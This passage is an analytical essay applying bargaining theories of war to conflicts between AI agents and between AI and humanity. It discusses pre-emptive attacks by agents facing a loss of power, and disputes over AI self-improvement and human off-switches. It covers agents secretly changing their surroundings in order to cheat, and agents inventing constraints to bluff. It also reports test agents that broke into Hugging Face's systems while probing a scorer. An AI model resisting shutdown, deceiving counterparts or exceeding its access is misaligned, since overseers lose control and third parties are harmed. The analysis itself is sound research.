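German leaders in 1914 similarly feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The fear made them more willing to risk a war that other causes, such as private information, then helped bring about.

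### How large and how fast the shift must be

Fearon's own model has no last period. Each side values the next period's prize at δ times the current one, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for patient sides. A makes the demands, and its odds of winning rise from p1 in the first period to p2 in every later one. B attacks immediately if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

The right-hand side is tiny when A and B are patient. Suppose δ is 0.9 and B would lose as much from war as one period's prize is worth. The right-hand side is then 0.01, so B attacks even if A's chance of winning is about to rise only from 0.30 to 0.35.

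How readily a shift in power leads to war depends on who sets the terms and how long the damage lasts. In Fearon's model, A makes the demands and war causes a one-time loss, which is small compared with an endless series of prizes. In Powell's model, B makes the offers and war destroys a fraction d of every future prize. If both sides are patient enough, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of each prize.

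Powell derives a general condition that covers both kinds of war discussed so far. Let V be the value of everything still to be divided, and let WA(t) and WB(t) be what A and B can expect by fighting at time t. If A is the rising side, bargaining breaks down when

δWA(t+1) − WA(t) > V − [WA(t) + WB(t)].

The left-hand side is the growth in what A can get by fighting, and the right-hand side is what a war would waste. The condition holds because A cannot credibly promise to accept less in the next period than it could then get by fighting. In the two-period example, with no discounting, what A can get by fighting rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and this increase of 0.3 is more than the 0.2 that war would waste.

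A slower shift in power can keep the peace. Suppose A's odds of winning a war rise from 0.3 to 0.9 in four half-period steps (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), with half a unit to divide at each. A's war value at these steps is 0.5, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.35. It falls after the second step, even though A's odds keep rising, because less remains to fight over. Its highest value is 0.15 above where it started, less than the 0.2 a war would waste. If B sets the terms, it can get 1.35 without fighting, compared with an expected 1.3 from war.

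First-strike advantages meet the same condition, because a side that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power to the opponent. Powell also counts disputes over indivisible prizes as commitment problems, since the sides could draw lots instead of fighting if the loser were sure to accept the result.

The model predicts that an AI agent about to lose power will attack just before the shift, but not if the shift is small enough or if someone guarantees the agent's later share. An agent that only wanted to harm its rival would have no reason to respond to that guarantee.

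### Bargaining over the sources of power

Sometimes the thing in dispute would make its owner stronger. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to restraint may have contributed to a war that both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

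A concession of this kind makes the next demand harder to resist, but it need not lead to war, according to later work by Fearon (1996) that Powell describes. If each small piece of territory changes the odds only slightly, A keeps asking for a little more, and B keeps conceding because each concession is slightly better than fighting. B may lose a great deal of territory this way without a war.

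War becomes possible when a small concession, such as control of a mountain pass, might greatly increase one side's chance of winning. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in that chance can lead to war if the sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result, too, depends on treating war's damage as a one-time loss. If the damage is lasting, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. For a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, the minimum is 0.25. Control of ordinary rivers and hills may not change the chance of winning that much.

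Goldstein expects similar disputes between humans and AI systems over whether the systems may improve themselves and whether humans may keep an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a limited amount also allows a limited shift in power. But Fearon's result suggests that limited shifts are the ones that can be negotiated, and Goldstein cites it when he argues that sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous. An off-switch may be harder to bargain over, because it may be impossible to concede only a small part of it.

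### The cost of staying armed

The models so far assume that peace uses up no resources, but a side may have to keep spending on defences to deter an attack. Powell points out that war can then use up fewer resources than peace. Suppose two equal sides share one unit in each period, and each must spend 0.15 of it on defence. An even split leaves each with 0.35. If a war destroyed a fifth of every future prize but left the winner with no rival to guard against, each would expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 per period from fighting. Both would prefer to disarm and keep 0.50 each, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

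In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Software agents could face a smaller version of this problem if they had to keep using computing time to watch each other.

### What changes for software agents

Rapid growth in power makes commitment problems worse. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more powerful as developers use more data and computing power, as some abilities appear suddenly, and as AI systems help build better ones. He writes about conflict between AI and humanity, but the same reasoning applies between two AI agents if one is about to receive a major upgrade. An upgrade can take effect between rounds of bargaining, leaving no time for the small steps that kept the peace in the four-step example.

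Copying can make the problem better or worse. An agent with a backup that its rival cannot reach would survive a first strike and could retaliate, so repeated dealings could deter attacks again. If the rival can delete every copy, however, the agents are in the same position as the gunslingers. Copying also makes computing power something like strategic territory, because an agent that gains more can run more copies of itself.

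Unlike states, many software agents answer to something like an enforcer, such as a platform operator who can freeze accounts or reverse payments. In the two-period example, A could sign a contract under which the operator holds 0.4 of the second unit for B. B would then receive 1.4 in total and A would receive 0.6, so both would do better than by fighting. But the contract is useful only if A cannot overpower or deceive the operator once A has grown stronger.

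A could also limit its own growth. If it kept its odds in the second period down to 0.6, it could demand at most 0.7 of the second unit. B would get the whole first unit and 0.3 of the second, which matches what it expects from fighting now. A would get 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it expects from a war. Fearon interprets an old practice of European diplomacy as this kind of limit: states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains so that the rivals would not attack. Goldstein similarly proposes capping increases in AI capabilities. In either case, the other side must be able to check that the limit is real and will last.

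### How AI agents might bind themselves

When no one can enforce a deal, AI agents might be able to make credible promises in ways that states cannot. Clifton proposes that agents share secrets by inspecting copies of each other, which would also let each check the other's commitments. The agents could also build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which he calls a "value handshake".

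Clifton cites a 2010 result by the economist Ehud Kalai and colleagues about agents with complete information. If such agents can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can coordinate random choices, such as by sharing a coin toss, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. Each gunslinger could adopt a program that holds fire if and only if the other's program does the same. Neither could then gain by switching to a program that shoots first. Holding fire in this way is one equilibrium among others, so the result does not guarantee that the agents will choose peace.

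The programs also have to be readable. Leskelä notes that early writers on AI safety often imagined systems with tidy designs that other systems could check. Developers now mostly train AI systems rather than design their reasoning by hand, and trained systems may be at least as opaque to each other as human brains are. Access to a system's internal connections may not be enough to understand it. Researchers have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of a worm but still cannot explain most of its behaviour.

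An agent could rebuild itself in a more transparent form, but Leskelä warns that it might first secretly change its surroundings in a way that would let it cheat later. A successor system raises a similar problem, because each side has to be sure the other has handed over everything that matters. If an agent sends a delegate with different goals to bargain for it, the other side still has to verify those goals.

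Agents might instead pay for an arbitrator with far more computing power to check their intentions. Leskelä doubts that the gains from trustworthy deals would always cover the cost. Simple automatic devices are easier to understand, but they cannot represent complicated contracts, and they can misfire. Leskelä gives the example of nuclear warning systems, where unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused launches.

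### Too late, or too dangerous

Clifton's doubts about whether AI systems will learn to inspect one another in time apply to checking commitments as well as to uncovering secrets. An agent that falls behind its rivals while rebuilding itself may also reasonably fear that they will attack before it finishes.

He also argues that being better able to make commitments could make some conflicts worse. Perfect commitment might prevent the fights described here, but a partial improvement could encourage agents to make more threats, some of which they would have to carry out. Agents might also commit to incompatible demands, and *The Commitment Races problem* describes their incentive to commit before they have thought carefully. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* discusses commitments that could limit the damage when those demands clash, although the results rest on assumptions that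 need further work.

Leskelä is less worried about threats, because proving a complicated commitment usually takes the other side's cooperation, and the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that it is real. The exception is a simple automatic device, which can make a destructive threat credible without the target's help. It therefore matters whether AI agents can build such devices before they can prove more complicated commitments, since a crude trigger is much easier to build than a reliable way to inspect a trained system.

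## Goods that cannot be divided, and sacred values

Some prizes can go to only one side. Suppose A and B want such a prize, each would win a war half the time, and each would suffer losses in the war equal to 0.2 of the prize's value. Fighting is then worth, on average, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 of the prize's value to each. If one side is given the prize, the other gets nothing and would gain 0.3 by fighting, so giving it to either side doesn't prevent war.

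Fearon offers a throne and, in domestic politics, abortion as possible examples of indivisible issues, though neither fully convinces him. He sees several ways around the problem. One side can pay the other, as with the $100 ticket, or they can link two disputes so that each gets its way in one, take turns, or draw lots. In the example, any payment between 0.3 and 0.7 from the side that gets the prize leaves both better off than a war would. European princes often bought and sold land before the age of nationalism, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. Mafia dons apparently avoided costly wars with each other by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

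States often find such arrangements impossible in practice. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The rival candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken so many conventions that it was unworkable at home. Fearon concludes that domestic politics, rather than the nature of thrones, ruled out a compromise. He argues similarly that nationalism made territory harder for leaders to trade, because giving it up became more politically damaging.

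### Who enforces the lottery?

Powell treats these disputes as commitment problems because war over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, with the losses of fighting added. A and B could toss a coin instead, which would give each the same chance of winning as war but be worth 0.5 to each rather than 0.3. However complicated the fight, there is always a lottery with the same odds and no fighting that both sides would prefer. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties choose binding arbitration because it gives them roughly the chances they would have in court, at lower cost.

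His argument also covers sides that love risk. In the earlier example, war was worth 0.3 to each of the two gamblers, and no division of the $100 satisfied them both. A coin toss for the whole sum would be worth 0.5 to each, so both would prefer it to war.

So there is always some deal that both sides prefer to war, but the difficulty is getting them to keep it. After the coin toss, the loser holds nothing and would gain 0.3 by fighting. If both sides foresee this, agreeing to the toss does not prevent war. Powell therefore counts two rationalist explanations of war, hidden information and commitment problems, instead of Fearon's three.

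He is right about the logic, but indivisibility still helps explain a particular fight. If the prize could be divided evenly, the division would need no enforcement, because neither side could gain by breaking it. The war in the example happens because the prize is indivisible and nobody can enforce a lottery, and changing either fact would prevent it.

Fearon's other remedies need different amounts of enforcement. If A keeps the prize and pays B a single sum in advance, B can take the money and fight anyway. Regular payments that stop when fighting starts work better, since B will keep the peace as long as they are worth more than the 0.3 it expects from fighting. Taking turns can work without an enforcer if both sides are patient, because each then expects about 0.5 from taking turns and only 0.3 from fighting.

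Turn-taking fails, however, if holding the prize makes the holder stronger. If the holder would win a war 90 percent of the time, it expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from fighting, so it will not hand over the prize when its turn ends. A throne strengthens its holder in this way, and so does the administrator password to a shared computer system. Taking turns should be enough for an ordinary server that only one software agent can use at a time.

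### Homelands and holy places

Powell's lottery assumes that people care only about who ends up with the prize. Many people who would risk a war for their homeland would be ashamed to stake it on a coin toss. If the shame of agreeing to the toss lowers its value to A by more than 0.2, the toss is worth less than 0.3 to A, and A would rather fight even if someone could enforce the result.

Several political scientists have argued that territory is often indivisible in this practical sense. Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that talks between a state and a discontented ethnic minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the land it lives on and the state regards that land as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds, and very unlikely if neither does. A state with several restless minorities might also refuse because giving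 way to one could encourage the rest. An observer who heard only the refusal could think the state believed the land was indivisible when it was really worried about its reputation.

Long time horizons can make these disputes worse. People who expect their nation to hold a territory forever may weigh a few years of war against centuries of possession, so the harm from fighting seems small compared with the territory's value. In the coin-toss example, as that harm falls towards zero, the loser's gain from fighting rises from 0.3 towards 0.5, so it takes a larger penalty to deter the loser from fighting.

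In *holy places*, a summary of his research, the political scientist Ron Hassner explains that religious groups try to keep rivals out of sacred sites because the rivals' rituals might defile them. Taking turns doesn't solve this if each side thinks the other's turn damages the site. Hassner sees coexistence as possible only at small folk sites that matter little to either religion. But *War on Sacred Grounds* (Hassner, 2025) also analyses compromises that reduced conflict in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. He stresses the role of religious authorities, who can reinterpret the rules about what a site requires.

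The anthropologist Richard Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that scholars have wrongly treated large territories like shrines. A shrine has clear boundaries, but believers' idea of a sacred land is usually abstract and may look little like the land on the map, so they can give up some of the ground while insisting that the idea remain whole. From 1972, for example, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel. Israel nevertheless transferred governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed Israeli settlements there in 2005. The case shows that a government may give up land it has called inseparable, but not that every believer agreed.

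Stacie Goddard traces indivisibility to the bargaining itself. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she argues that politicians justify their claims in whatever language will win them an advantage, and that this language can later trap them. Some justifications rule out recognizing the other side's claim as legitimate. Goddard applies this to Ulster, where she thinks politicians made the territory indivisible as they competed for support over Irish self-rule. In her summary of a later book, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she adds that most of these politicians were not trying to provoke an intractable conflict.

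Goddard's account fits Fearon's suspicion that domestic politics is usually what prevents a compromise. The process it describes also resembles tying hands, except that the politicians don't intend to make retreat impossible. Toft, whom Sosis quotes, replies that the origin of a belief matters in practice only if the belief is easy to change. Knowing that speeches caused the problem doesn't help a negotiator who faces a public that will not split a city.

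### Offering money for what is sacred

If some people really refuse to put a price on a disputed thing, paying them for it could fail in a way the bargaining model does not predict. Psychologists call something a sacred value if people treat it as something that cannot be traded for ordinary goods, and they call such a trade a taboo trade-off. Philip Tetlock and others studied these trade-offs in the laboratory, mostly by giving American students hypothetical choices. Participants tended to react with outrage when asked to trade a sacred value for money, although they could accept trading one sacred value for another. But many seemed willing to compromise if the stakes were high enough, so some researchers called these values "pseudosacred".

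Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied this question in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* by surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed participants as moral absolutists if they rejected any trade-off, however much it would benefit their people. Moral absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and around 80 percent of the refugees.

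The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. One version contained only the painful compromise, another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table shows one experiment per group. All the deals would have created two states.

| Group | The compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
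|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
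| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants reported their anger and disgust at the deal and predicted how much their own group would support violence against it. Refugees also said how much joy they would feel if they heard about a suicide attack.

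The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among participants who were not absolutists, as the bargaining model would predict, but increased both among absolutists. The pattern also appeared when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money. The increases were statistically significant, but Ginges and colleagues report only significance tests and charts, with no numerical estimate of their size.

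Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The researchers report that they multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by 0.52, of intense support for violence among settlers by 0.25, and of joy at a suicide attack among refugees by 0.52. If 20 percent of students had been intensely angry at the plain deal, a factor of 0.52 would lower that to about 11 percent. The evidence on settlers' support for violence is less consistent than the factor of 0.25 suggests, because the drop in their average score narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

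The researchers tested whether symbolic concessions work simply by making the other side look more trustworthy, which would help with a commitment problem. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal peacefully. This favours the researchers' own explanation, that absolutists object less to giving up something sacred when their opponent does the same.

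In a 2018 essay published by Library of Social Science, Scott Atran, one of the researchers, later reported that material offers could also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. These results come from the same group, so they are not independent confirmation.

These survey answers don't show what people would do if they had to choose. The participants had no power to accept or reject a treaty and lost nothing by answering as they did, and someone holding out for better terms would also claim that no benefit could ever be enough. Because participants were randomly assigned, the added benefit probably caused the extra anger, but it is a guess that such anger would lead to war. Ginges and colleagues argue that a shift of a few percentage points in a leader's popularity could decide an election.

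Two interviews from 2006 suggest that leaders may be more open to a deal than absolutist language implies, provided the other side first makes a symbolic concession. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologized for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state.

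### Refusals by AI agents

Developers and users can give an AI agent a hard constraint, meaning a rule it should follow whatever anyone offers. For example, an agent that sells its owner's data might have orders never to release personal records. If the owner would not sell those records at any price, no acceptable deal exists, and the agent's refusal is not a bargaining failure. But if the owner would gladly sell a version with the names removed, at a price the buyer would pay, and the agent refuses to discuss the data at all, the two sides miss a deal because the rule blocks more than the owner wanted.

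An agent also has a reason to invent constraints, because it can get better terms if it seems unable to concede. So the other side has little reason to believe "my instructions forbid it" unless it can check the instructions.

Studies of taboo trade-offs in bargaining between language models are hard to find, and the nearest recent work does not test whether models will accept payment to give way. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a model of polite speech to estimate how language models weigh competing aims when choosing what to say. They found that these weights shifted most early in post-training, and that the choice of base model and its original training data had lasting effects. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*,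 found that models often broke cultural taboos they knew about when a harmless-looking question concealed the taboo. This second result matters for studies of bargaining because a model that can state a rule may not follow it.

A better way to test a claimed constraint is to offer the agent, in private, more than the concession would cost it. Suppose an agent running a shared server claims that it may never interrupt a job. Interrupting one would cost it $30, and another agent offers $100. If the deal were public, ten other agents would press for the same treatment, at a cost to the server agent of $10 each, so accepting would leave it $30 worse off. It would therefore refuse in public even if it were bluffing. In private it would gain $70 by accepting, so a bluffing agent should take the money and an agent with a real constraint should still refuse. A private offer of $20 would not distinguish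 the two, because even a bluffing agent would turn it down.

The offer must also be final, because a bluffing agent may otherwise hold out for more, and the agent must believe that nobody else will find out. Experimenters should first check that the agent accepts payment for ordinary favours, since one that ignores money altogether would refuse the offer even without a constraint. Even a refusal under these conditions may not be absolute. The moral absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza became angrier when offered money but softened when the other side gave up something sacred of its own. An experimenter who varied only the price would have missed this effect.

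## Causes outside the three: unpaid costs, failed coordination and error

Bargaining can fail for reasons other than secrets, unenforceable promises and indivisible prizes, so anyone diagnosing a breakdown has to rule out the alternatives. Clifton has drawn up a systematic list of causes for agents that maximize expected utility, meaning they choose the option with the best average result given their preferences and beliefs. He argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, the list covers every way such agents can reach an outcome they all like less than some alternative.

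### Is the list complete?

Clifton's argument is informal and works by elimination. Suppose two agents know everything about each other's options and payoffs. A result by Kalai and colleagues implies that they have a peaceful equilibrium if they can draw lots and make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. If every equilibrium involves a fight, they must lack at least one of these abilities. If they don't know everything about each other, the cause of a fight may be private information that they can't or won't disclose.

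The causes so far are Fearon's three, although in his main text Clifton treats a lottery over a holy site as a commitment problem, as Powell does. Agents can also fight when a peaceful equilibrium is available. They may settle into a worse equilibrium, which Clifton considers unlikely, or guess wrongly what the other will do, which he calls miscoordination. Miscoordination is his main addition to Fearon's list. He also mentions an agent that refuses to cooperate because it suspects the other of punishing cooperators, but he finds this implausible.

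One gap in the argument is that mutual optimism can rule out every deal even when the agents keep no secrets, if they draw different conclusions from the same public evidence. Fearon would say that at least one of them has reasoned badly, because he follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information must reach the same beliefs. Clifton requires only that agents act on their own beliefs, so by his standard both may be rational and still fight, with nothing hidden and every means of enforcing a deal. *The Reasons for Wars*, by the economists Jackson and Morelli (2009), does list inconsistent beliefs as a cause of war.

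They also point out that bargaining among three or more parties can fail even with complete information, a divisible prize and enforceable agreements. Suppose three equally strong countries each hold a third of all wealth, and any two of them could conquer the other and keep 0.94 between them after the costs of war. Every agreement gives some country at least a third, so the other two hold at most 0.67 and would gain by attacking it. All three would prefer a division of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 to a war that left them with 0.47, 0.47 and nothing. But the country with 0.04 could then join one of the others in attacking the remaining one.

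Clifton's argument does not cover this problem because an equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, so two agents might still gain by changing theirs together. The problem can also arise in a dispute between two sides if one side consists of factions that cannot agree on what to accept.

A larger gap arises because Clifton judges a conflict by the preferences of the agents who fight it. Agents who represent other people may be content with a fight that is a disaster for those people.

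### Agents that do not pay for the fight

Fearon leaves aside leaders who do not bear the losses from their wars, and he remarks that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject. In economics, an agent's principal is the person or country it acts for. Agency slack results when the agent decides whether to fight but does not bear all of the principal's losses.

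Suppose two owners each send an agent to bargain over a prize worth 1. A fight would give each side an even chance of winning and cost each owner 0.2, so both owners would accept any division that gives each of them between 0.3 and 0.7. If each agent values the prize as its owner does but bears only a tenth of the cost, a fight costs the agent 0.02, so neither agent will accept less than 0.48, and the range of acceptable shares shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52.

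A deal still exists, so the unpaid cost does not cause a fight by itself. How it changes the risk of a fight depends on which agent escapes the cost. In the earlier example, where A makes a single demand without knowing B's cost, A's cost was 0.1 and the chance of a fight was 37.5 percent. If A sends an agent that bears only a tenth of A's cost, the agent demands 0.695 instead of 0.65, and the chance of a fight rises to about 49 percent. A might hardly notice, because its average payoff falls only from 0.556 to 0.551, while B's falls from 0.378 to 0.353. If B also sends an agent that bears a tenth of B's cost, the chance of a fight returns to 37.5 percent, because it depends only on the ratio of the two sides' costs.

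A reward for victory can eliminate the range. Suppose each agent also earns a bonus of 0.1 for winning a fight and none for settling. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.02 = 0.53 to each agent, and no division gives both of them that much.

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models this problem for countries. It defines a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country does. A leader who would keep much of the plunder or win personal glory has a bias above 1, and one who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

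In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. A war costs each country 10, and the loser also gives up 40 to the winner. Each country's expected gain is 20 and its expected loss is 30. An unbiased leader prefers peace and would pay up to 10 to keep it. A leader with a bias of 3 triples any gain, so he counts the expected gain as 60 and wants war. He would accept a payment of 10 instead, because he counts it as 30. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war.

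In this model, two unbiased leaders never fight if whoever receives a payment can commit to peace. Jackson and Morelli suggest this may help explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

A country may nevertheless want a biased leader. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from a country with an unbiased leader. Choosing a biased leader benefits a country as long as the other country does not do the same. The choice is riskier if nobody knows in advance how much the winner of a war could take. If the winner could take 60 instead of 40, the biased leader would demand about 17 to stay at peace, the unbiased leader would still pay at most 10, and they would fight. A later extension of the model, *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, finds that a country able to select its leader always selects one biased towards war,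 and that war sometimes comes only after a long delay.

The same reasoning applies to software agents. A company might train a purchasing agent to get the lowest price without penalizing it for delay, legal fees or damaged relations with suppliers. The agent would hold out for three days to save $50 even if the delay cost the company $400. An agent rewarded only for reaching agreement would concede too much. Companies might also deploy hawkish agents on purpose, for the same reason a country might choose a hawkish leader.

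An agent that ignores how its actions affect others can harm them without wishing to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The intrusion did harm without evident hostility, but it was not a breakdown in the sense used here, because the agents and Hugging Face were not bargaining.

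### When both sides want a deal

Two sides can also fight when both want a deal, can enforce one and have no secrets from each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. If each expects the other to swerve, they crash.

Bargaining can become a game of Chicken if the sides make binding demands at the same time. Suppose each can demand either 0.4 or 0.6 of a prize. If both demand 0.4, they share the remaining 0.2, and if both demand 0.6, they fight. The table shows A's payoff first and B's second.

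| | B demands 0.4 | B demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.4 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| A demands 0.6 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Each side does better by demanding 0.6 if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to do so. If both put that chance at 40 percent, both demand 0.6 and they fight. They were wrong only about what the other would demand. Mutual optimism about winning plays no part, since both know the odds are even.

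Fearon doubts that failed coordination explains many wars, but he is considering a different game, the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each chases a hare instead if he expects the other to. Similarly, each of two states might want to attack only if it expects the other to. He thinks communication should easily solve this problem, and he finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the outcome both prefer.

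Communication may be less effective if the states are unsure of each other's motives. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe the Hobbesian trap. Suppose that striking first is an advantage and that a few states would attack whatever they expected the other to do. States only slightly reluctant to attack then do so for fear of facing one of these. More reluctant states have to fear both groups, so they attack too, and under some conditions the process continues until every state attacks. This can happen even if the chance of facing a state determined to attack is close to zero. Talking can reduce the danger, but in general only a binding treaty removes it. The trap depends on hidden motives and the advantage of striking first, so it belongs with private information and commitment problems as much as with failed coordination.

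Talk has a more basic weakness in Chicken, because a side that is about to demand 0.4 wants the other to believe it will demand 0.6, so its announcements prove little. A binding announcement would work if one side made it first, because the other would then settle for 0.4. But each side wants to be first, and both may commit before either learns what the other has done. Schelling illustrated this danger with two people who bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer once signed, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible offers and lose the sale. Software agents that send binding bids over a slow network could have the same problem.

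### Commitments that collide

Clifton therefore does not expect better communication or more credible promises to eliminate these fights. Agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, even if they can prove their commitments afterwards. He suggests that they adopt fallback rules, so that if their demands clash, they try another bargaining procedure before fighting.

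In the example, the fallback could be a coin toss to decide who gets 0.6 and who gets 0.4. A clash would then be worth 0.5 to each side instead of 0.3, and both would demand 0.6 because that would be better whatever the other did. They would avoid fighting, but they would need the coin toss every time. Both must also have accepted the same fallback before their demands clash.

Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would behave much as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to commit itself. A fallback rule would not help, because neither wants a compromise.

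In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side can try to bind itself to a demand, for instance by moving soldiers into disputed territory, but the attempt may not make retreat impossible. Suppose each side starts with half of a prize worth 1, would win a war half the time and would lose 0.2 by fighting. An attempt to commit succeeds with probability 0.5. If only one side succeeds, it can demand 0.7, the most the other would concede to avoid war. If both succeed, they fight, and if both fail, they keep half each.

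With these numbers, trying to commit raises a side's average payoff by 0.10 if the other does not try and by 0.05 if it does. If the attempt itself uses up less than 0.05, both sides try. They then fight a quarter of the time, and each averages less than 0.45, although each would have had 0.50 if neither had tried. This is closer to a commitment problem than to miscoordination, because each side gains by trying whatever the other does, and neither can promise not to try. If the attempt uses up between 0.05 and 0.10, the game becomes Chicken, and each side wants to try only if the other will not.

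Making war more destructive can increase the risk of war. If fighting costs each side 0.3 instead of 0.2, a side that alone succeeds in committing can demand 0.8, and both sides try to commit whenever an attempt costs less than 0.075. In Fearon's basic model, higher costs of war only widen the range of acceptable deals. Here they also increase the gain from forcing the other side to choose between conceding and fighting.

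Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to support their claims. Local commanders then took actions that their governments had not foreseen, the two forces clashed, and neither government felt able to back down. According to the historian they cite, neither had wanted to fight.

### Mistakes

An agent may also misread the rules, get a sum wrong or lose track of what the two sides have agreed. Such mistakes can look like any of the strategic causes:

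- An agent with even odds and a cost of 0.2 adds the cost instead of subtracting it, and so values a fight at 0.7 instead of 0.3. It refuses an even split, and an observer may think that it is bluffing.
- An agent wrongly believes that another round of offers will follow. It rejects a final offer that it would otherwise have accepted, as if it had committed itself to a higher demand.
- A language model loses an earlier agreement from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. It then demands more than it had agreed to, and seems to be breaking its promise.

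Jackson and Morelli count an action as rational if it is the best one given the agent's beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. By this standard, an agent that misunderstands the rules may still act rationally. But the other side would not help by revealing its secrets or guaranteeing the deal, because the agent would still misunderstand the rules.

A mistake can also lead an agent to accept a deal that is worse for it than fighting. Negotiations do not break down in that case, so a researcher who looks only at failed negotiations will miss the mistake. These deals are useful evidence of error, because a bluffing or hostile agent has no reason to accept them.

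Chance makes individual cases hard to diagnose. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The "error" in his title is the part of the outcome that a theory leaves unexplained, not a leader's mistake. In the example where A demands 0.65, A makes the same demand every time, and whether they fight depends on which version of B it meets. A single breakdown is therefore weak evidence of its cause. The observations in the table would be more convincing if they recurred over many encounters.

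| Possible cause | What would count as evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Private information | The fights stop when each side learns the other's true strength and costs before bargaining |
| Commitment problem | The sides fight even with complete information, but stop when someone guarantees the deal |
| Indivisibility | The fights stop when the sides can divide the prize or pay each other for it, with no added enforcement |
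| Unpaid costs | The agents settle once they bear the full cost of a fight to their principals |
| Miscoordination | The sides settle when one hears the other's binding demand before making its own |
| Different beliefs from the same evidence | The fights continue after the sides share all they know, but stop when they accept a common estimate of the odds |
| Hostile preference | An agent pays to harm the other even when it gains nothing else by doing so |
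| Error | The agent states the rules or its own payoffs wrongly, sometimes accepts deals worse than fighting, and settles after someone corrects it |

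## Laboratory tests of commitment problems with people

In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell two people everything about each other's options and payoffs, let power shift from one to the other, and vary whether their promises are binding. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with historical wars. The participants play for money, and a "fight" usually means that one refuses the other's offer, both pay a fee, and a computer draws the winner.

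### When the future matters more

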